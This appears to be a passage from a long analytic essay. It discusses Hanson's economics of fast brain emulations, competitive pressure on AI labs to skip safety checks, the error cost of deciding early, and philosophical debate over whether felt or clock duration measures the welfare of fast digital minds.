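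Hanson infers that ems who often talk to each other would choose similar speeds, so speeds would cluster around a few common standards. Ems who deal with humans would run near human speed. If ems of different speeds had to meet, the slower one could temporarily move to faster hardware. He also expects peak speeds to fall as firms and cities grow, because ems would want to talk naturally to colleagues farther away. The argument is sound for work that needs conversation, but ems who mostly work alone could run at any speed and exchange written messages.

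### Fast bosses

Hanson expects the fastest ems to have the most power. In a negotiation or argument, the faster side has longer to think between replies. A fast em can also do several jobs that need close coordination, such as managing different parts of a company, which avoids misunderstandings between managers. Faster ems would tend to be richer because each hour of their time is worth more. In the extreme case, one very fast boss fills the top thousand or more posts in a large firm and owns much of it.

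In a smaller example from one of his talks, Hanson describes 256 workers who report to 64 line managers. A human firm organised in teams of four would need another 21 managers above the line managers. Hanson replaces those 21 with one boss who runs 21 times faster than everyone else.

A critic asked why only the boss should be fast. Sixteen workers, four line managers and one boss, all running at 16 times the basic speed, would do about the same work in the same time as Hanson's firm. Under Hanson's cost formula, each em costs m for memory plus c for each unit of speed. His firm therefore costs 321m + 341c per hour, while the critic's equal-speed firm is cheaper at 21m + 336c.

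Hanson's defence is that fast ems have to be close together to talk naturally, and central sites cost more. He adds that many tasks need to be done at a particular time, so finishing sooner brings little benefit. The critic replied that even ems in cheap places would have plenty of neighbours to talk to. The critic's objection seems strong against large speed gaps within a firm, at least where speed is cheap and the work does not have to keep pace with customers or machines. It is much less reassuring to people who cannot speed up at all.

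Another objection is that ems might not need bosses. If a firm can copy a worker for ten minutes to do one task, it could be run more like a computer program than a hierarchy. But some projects would still need bosses. For example, fifty researchers whose experiments depend on each other's results need someone to decide which line of work deserves more effort.

Speed in arguments is also a relative advantage, so if both sides double their speed, neither gains on the other but both pay for the extra speed. A slower party can insist on written terms with a deadline in days, or hire a fast agent to negotiate. Hiring an agent favours the rich, since AI companies already charge far more per hour for faster services.

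Ordinary humans might still do well from owning shares in a fast economy, if fast minds respect their property. Critics of Hanson's talk doubted that they would. A society that runs a thousand times faster than its human investors goes through a thousand years of politics in one calendar year. Suppose each of those thousand years carries a 0.1% chance of a revolution that wipes out investors. Human savings would then have only a 37% chance of lasting one calendar year. Hanson compares humans to retirees, whom workers could rob but generally don't. One of his defenders added that many ems would be investors too and would oppose confiscation. That is a good reason not to expect a deliberate campaign against humans, but it gives less protection against upheavals that ruin human and em investors alike.

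### Skipping safety checks

Competition can make speed dangerous even if everyone understands the danger. Suppose two companies are equally close to a product worth 100 to whoever finishes first and nothing to the other. An accident would destroy all of that value, and a month-long safety check cuts the chance of one from 20% to 2%. If both companies check, each has an even chance of winning and expects 49. If only one skips the check, it wins the race and expects 80. If both skip it, each expects 40. Skipping is better for each company whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both checked. Skipping would still be better for each company even if the unchecked product had a 50% chance of an accident. These figures don't include any harm to other people.

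Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each leading AI company can slow its own work but not that of the others. Company policy provides some evidence of the resulting pressure. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed.

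Real companies do sometimes slow down alone, so the example is too pessimistic in this respect. OpenAI put a major training run on hold in 2026, and its new safety monitoring takes about 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. A company that fears accidents, lawsuits or new regulation has more to lose than the prize, and second place in the AI market is worth far more than nothing. But a company that has slowed down still has reason to want its rivals to do the same. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs, but notes that agreement may be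 difficult.

Anything that makes skipping the check less profitable would help. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the labs and for government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with publication, which one company can do right away without slowing down, and leaving contracts and laws for later. Publication is an easy first step because it requires so little, but for that reason it barely changes the payoffs in the example. Only a binding rule on both companies, with a way to verify compliance, would remove the gain from skipping the check.

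### Deciding early

Sandberg's last warning is that fast decisions may rest on little data. If independent observations arrive at a rate r and each varies around the true value with standard deviation σ, the typical error of their average after a time T is

error = σ / √(rT)

A decision made k times sooner is based on 1/k as many observations, so its sampling error is √k times larger. For example, deciding a hundred times sooner makes the error ten times larger.

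For example, suppose a shop tests two versions of a web page, each with 1,000 visitors a day, and about 5% of visitors buy something. After one day, the typical error in the measured difference is about one percentage point, which would hide a real improvement of half a point. After 16 days the error is a quarter as large, and the improvement starts to show. A computer that calculates the averages a million times faster would not give the shop its answer any sooner, because the shop still has to wait for customers to visit.

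The best time to decide depends on what errors and delay cost. If the cost of an error is a times its square, and each unit of delay costs b, the total expected cost is aσ²/(rT) + bT. It is lowest when

T = σ √(a / (r·b))

Thinking speed does not appear in this formula. If delay becomes a hundred times more harmful, the best waiting time falls to a tenth. Waiting is better than acting quickly when mistakes are serious, when new observations are still likely to change the decision, and especially when nobody can reverse it. Acting at once is better during a computer outage, where every minute costs money and engineers can undo a failed repair. Waiting for more observations will not remove a bias that they all share.

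However, a fast mind can also wait longer before deciding. If a decision is due at noon and the analysis takes an hour, a slow mind has to stop collecting data at eleven. A mind that needs one second can keep collecting until just before noon, so it can base its decision on more data. It loses this advantage if its rivals are just as fast and the first to act wins, because each then has a reason to act before noon.

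## Whether a faster mind has more welfare at stake

The question of whether a faster mind has more welfare at stake comes from a literature on fast minds that grew up alongside Sandberg's work, and Sandberg does not raise it in his abstract. Suppose a human and a software mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain are both in equally intense pain for one minute. Is that minute worse for the software mind? The question assumes that software can be conscious, which is disputed.

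Objective duration is how long an experience lasts by an outside clock, and felt duration is how long it seems from the inside. The two pains have the same objective duration, but if the fast mind has a thousand minutes' worth of experience in that minute, its pain seems to last 16 hours and 40 minutes. Many writers assume that felt duration is what counts, but the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that nobody has yet given a good reason to think so.

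### The case for felt duration

Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in which an uploaded brain runs a thousand times faster than the original. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write that if a digital mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, subjective time seems the correct measure of how much it gains from a longer life.

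On this view, a rich digital mind could buy more welfare by paying for more hardware and living through more in the same time, whereas a rich human still gets only one year of life per year. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimates for the cost of extra speed. They add that the argument should also appeal to people who care more about benefiting existing individuals than about creating new ones, because a mind that already exists can speed up.

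Digital minds could therefore hold most future welfare, but speed is only one reason. Shulman and Bostrom also expect such minds to be cheap to support and easy to copy, and perhaps capable of more intense pleasure. One critic, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that they conflate the claim that one digital mind could gain more than a human from the same resources with the claim that many digital minds could together gain more. The second claim could be true even if speed added nothing to anyone's welfare.

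Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives a short argument for felt duration. It compares five minutes of pain at the ordinary rate with ten minutes of the same pain while time seems to pass twice as fast, and holds that the two feel exactly alike. If the value of an experience depends only on what it is like to have it, they are equally bad. According to the post, the extra minutes of pain don't make the second case worse, because more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the rate at which time seems to pass is different.

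### Evidence from animals

In a 2020 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft argued that felt duration matters to animal welfare. He treats the badness of a pain as its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. If the same electric shock hurts one person more than another, its moral importance depends on how much it hurts, not on the strength of the current. Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently.

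In an online summary of his paper, Mogensen replied that the analogy does not support felt duration. The strength of the current corresponds to how long a hand stays on a hot stove, and the pain corresponds to how long the burning sensation lasts. We can agree that only the sensation matters and still time it with a clock. *The subject in subjective time*, which defends felt duration, also calls Schukraft's justification incomplete because it overlooks the idea that time matters as a measure of how much experience there is.

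Schukraft estimated a chance of about 70% that some species experience time at least twice as fast as others for at least half their waking lives. He expected the fastest species to experience time no more than a hundred times as fast as the slowest, with humans near the middle of the range and songbirds and honeybees at 2 to 10 times the human rate.

Some of the evidence comes from flickering lights. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, and the rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. It is about 60 flashes a second (60 Hz) for humans and 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird that hunts insects. The flycatcher's limit is about 2.4 times the human one, but this does not show that a minute feels 2.4 times as long to it.

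In Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, Schukraft gave only about a 40% chance that these figures roughly track felt duration, even under ideal conditions. A person's flicker-fusion threshold falls in dim light, but their experience does not slow down. Bats and rats rely mainly on other senses, so a visual test may underrate them. Tsetse flies have very fast vision, but they may use it mostly to trigger fixed reflexes, which need not involve conscious experience. Even if the figures track felt duration, they need not be proportional to it.

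Newer evidence covers more species but doesn't close this gap. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world” more quickly than others* (2026) reports on a study of 237 species, which found that an animal's pace of life strongly predicts how quickly it processes what it sees. The university's announcement also says that animals experience time itself at very different speeds. The finding doesn't establish this, because fast-moving animals would benefit from fast vision however long a minute feels to them.

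### What felt duration might consist of

Mogensen first separates felt duration from judged duration, which is only a belief about how much time has passed. If someone has six minutes of pain but always believes it lasted five, the mistake does not make the pain any less bad. So if felt duration matters, it must involve some difference in the experience itself. Psychologists have found some evidence that felt and judged duration vary independently. For sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's reports of how fast time seemed to pass were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted.

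A fast mind running at its usual speed would not feel that time was dragging, and presumably neither does a hummingbird. Mogensen therefore asks what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and whether the normal level of that variable could differ between kinds of mind. He considers two candidates for the variable.

The first is the speed of thought, which the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use to explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies. One driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. On this theory, the driver's thoughts sped up, so events outside seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen finds the theory plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts move faster. Racing thoughts might make a pain more intense, for instance by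 causing panic, but then the added harm comes from the intensity.

This is convincing for a person whose thoughts speed up while the pain continues as before, but less so for a fast emulation, in which the processes that produce the pain also speed up. The theory also needs a unit for amounts of thought, and Mogensen doubts that one exists for minds very different from ours.

The second candidate is the number of frames. Some researchers think conscious experience is a series of separate frames, like a film. In one experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which were shifted to one side. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests the brain updates experience in blocks. The philosopher Carla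 Merino-Rajme proposes that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer if it takes up more frames.

Mogensen objects to the view that a pain with twice as many frames contains twice as much pain, because a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. A minute of that mind's pain would contain no separate frames, infinitely many, or one unbroken experience. If it counts as one experience, counting frames implies that eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second. A defender of the view could count frames only in minds that have them, but would then need another way to compare those minds with continuous ones.

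Mogensen finds two possible reasons why the frames themselves should matter. One is that a mind with more frames feels peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out. Some philosophers think that badness rises faster than intensity. If, for illustration, it rises with the square of intensity, a pain that alternates between intensities of 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, compared with 25 for a steady pain of 5. But this gives no reason to think that extra frames make a steady pain worse.

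The other possibility is that experience flickers on and off, with each frame a brief burst of pain followed by a gap of unconsciousness. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. Packing the bursts closer together can at most remove the gaps, so the pain gets worse by a factor of no more than

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If bursts and gaps are equally long, the pain can become at most twice as bad. To make it a million times worse in this way, the gaps would have to be almost a million times as long as the bursts. A mind with ten bursts a second would then be conscious for only a ten-millionth of a second in each. If the bursts also get shorter as they come faster, the increase could disappear. Even if the gaps exist, the pain gets worse because it fills more clock time, so this is not an argument for measuring pain by felt duration.

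### The simulated life of Simone

Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more persuasive than any theory of felt duration. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times at different speeds. One simulation takes decades and another less than an hour, which for an 80-year life means running about 700,000 times faster than the original. If the simulations are conscious, each copy has the same experiences in the same order. It seems natural to conclude that all the lives feel equally good or bad, and that clock time is therefore irrelevant.

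Mogensen considers two arguments for that conclusion. The first is that none of the copies could tell which life was theirs, and that experiences nobody can tell apart are equally good or bad. But comparing two lives moment by moment requires deciding which moments to pair. If we pair them by the clock, the lives look very different, because after half an hour the fast copy may be middle-aged and the slow one newborn. If we pair them by felt time, the lives match, but we have already assumed that felt time is the right measure.

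We could instead accept any pairing that makes the moments match. Mogensen objects with the example of a mind that feels a steady pain for one second and remembers only the last few milliseconds. An identical mind feels the same pain for two seconds. If we pair each moment t in the first experience with the moment 2t in the second, the paired moments don't differ in any way the mind could notice, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

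This defeats the general principle, but a narrower version may survive. At a fixed speed, a computer would need twice as many steps to simulate two seconds of pain as to simulate one second, whereas all of Simone's copies go through the same steps. A defender of felt duration could count steps, but would still have to explain why steps matter and time does not.

The second argument is that if minds are computations, and the theory of computation describes only a sequence of states, then the time spent in each state should make no difference to the mind. Mogensen replies that such a model leaves time out because it is abstract. Conscious experience unfolds in time, so a model without time is presumably incomplete, and we should not infer from its omission that time is irrelevant.

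In an online discussion of the paper, one reader tried to defend the argument without relying on any theory of computation. The reader described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, except that one runs twice as fast for half as long, and thought that any plausible theory should give their pleasures and pains the same total value. Mogensen answered that if the reason is that the same states occur in the same order, this is another timeless description and has the same weakness. He added that he wasn't claiming that the two brains differ in welfare, only that this was a bad argument for their welfare being equal. When the reader asked what such a description fails to explain, Mogensen said only that experience unfolds in time, which the reader did not find important.

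Neither side has a decisive argument. Mogensen shows that the usual arguments for felt duration rely heavily on intuition. But the intuition about the two brains is strong, and rejecting it has odd results. If clock time is the measure, running a happy simulation at half speed doubles the value of its happiness without adding any thoughts or feelings. Mogensen does not commit to clock time, and thinks it possible that neither kind of duration matters in itself.

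Another reader pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the wait between steps, while signals cross the chip as fast as before. If a simulated mind is conscious only while signals are moving, slow and fast simulations on the same chip contain equal amounts of experience, measured in clock time. If signals take half a nanosecond to settle and the chip takes one step every microsecond, then 1 + y/x is 2,000, and speeding up that chip could make a minute of pain up to 2,000 times worse even if only clock time counts. The idea that experience depends on moving signals is a guess, but the example shows that the limit need not be small for every machine.

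### What turns on the answer

The table shows how long a human would have to feel pain of the same intensity for it to be as bad as the pain in a mind running at a thousand times human speed. The last column uses Mogensen's limit for bursts and gaps of equal length.

| Pain of the fast mind | If felt duration counts | If clock duration counts | If removing equal gaps counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute by the clock | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 minute | At most 2 minutes |
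| One minute as felt (0.06 seconds by the clock) | 1 minute | 0.06 seconds | At most 0.12 seconds |

Which view is right also affects how a digital mind should be treated. Suppose one has to go through an experience that would be an hour of pain at normal speed. Running the mind a thousand times faster would end the pain in 3.6 seconds. This would greatly reduce the harm if clock time counts, but would make no difference if felt time does.

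They also disagree about the best use of hardware. If cost is proportional to speed and memory is cheap, as in Hanson's estimates for ems, the same budget could run one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed. Both options contain the same amount of felt time, but the slow minds have a thousand times more clock time in total. So even if clock duration counts, digital minds as a whole could matter enormously because of their number rather than their speed.

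All this concerns pleasure and pain, but speed may matter much less if welfare consists in getting what one wants. The reader who proposed the two brains gave the example of people who want to marry and have children. Someone who experiences time twice as fast does not obviously have twice as much at stake in whether they do.

Mogensen puts the chance of morally important differences between animals in their experience of time at 10 to 30%, well below Schukraft's 70%. His doubt is more about whether such differences matter than whether they exist. A small chance that felt duration matters does not settle how much weight to give fast digital minds, because the answer also depends on whose minute we treat as having a fixed value. Suppose someone gives felt duration a 10% chance of being the right measure and clock duration 90%. If a human minute has the same value on both views, a minute for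 a mind running a thousand times faster is worth about 101 human minutes on average (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1). If the fast mind's minute has the same value on both views instead, a human minute is worth 0.9001 of it on average, so the fast mind's minute is worth only about 1.1 human minutes.

### Forecasts of digital welfare

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert gave a 73% chance that somebody will create a digital mind, defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Caviola and Saad also asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long after that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as various numbers of humans. The median estimates were one year to match a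 thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

Some experts expected growth to reach these levels only after centuries, or never. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who think digital minds are likely or important. The forecasts are about how much welfare such minds could have, not whether their lives would go well.

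Some participants cited speed, among other reasons, for expecting rapid growth, though the report notes that speed would add nothing to welfare if welfare depends on objective duration. Participants also estimated what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero, so most of these experts seem to expect growth to come mainly from the number of minds.

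Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, predicts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with very wide uncertainty. His looser definition counts systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. One of his methods estimates demand for each use, such as virtual friends or office workers. The other converts projected computing power into a number of individuals.

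To compare kinds of digital mind, Shiller multiplies the number of each kind by the hours they run each year and a score for how mind-like they are. This formula has no term for speed, so an hour counts the same for a mind at human speed as for one a thousand times faster. If felt duration matters rather than clock duration, each kind's total would also need to be multiplied by its speed. Shiller assumes that virtual friends will run for six hours a week. The correction may be small for them, because he sees no obvious reason for them to spend much more subjective time in a conversation than the people they talk to, though they might if extra computing became cheap enough.
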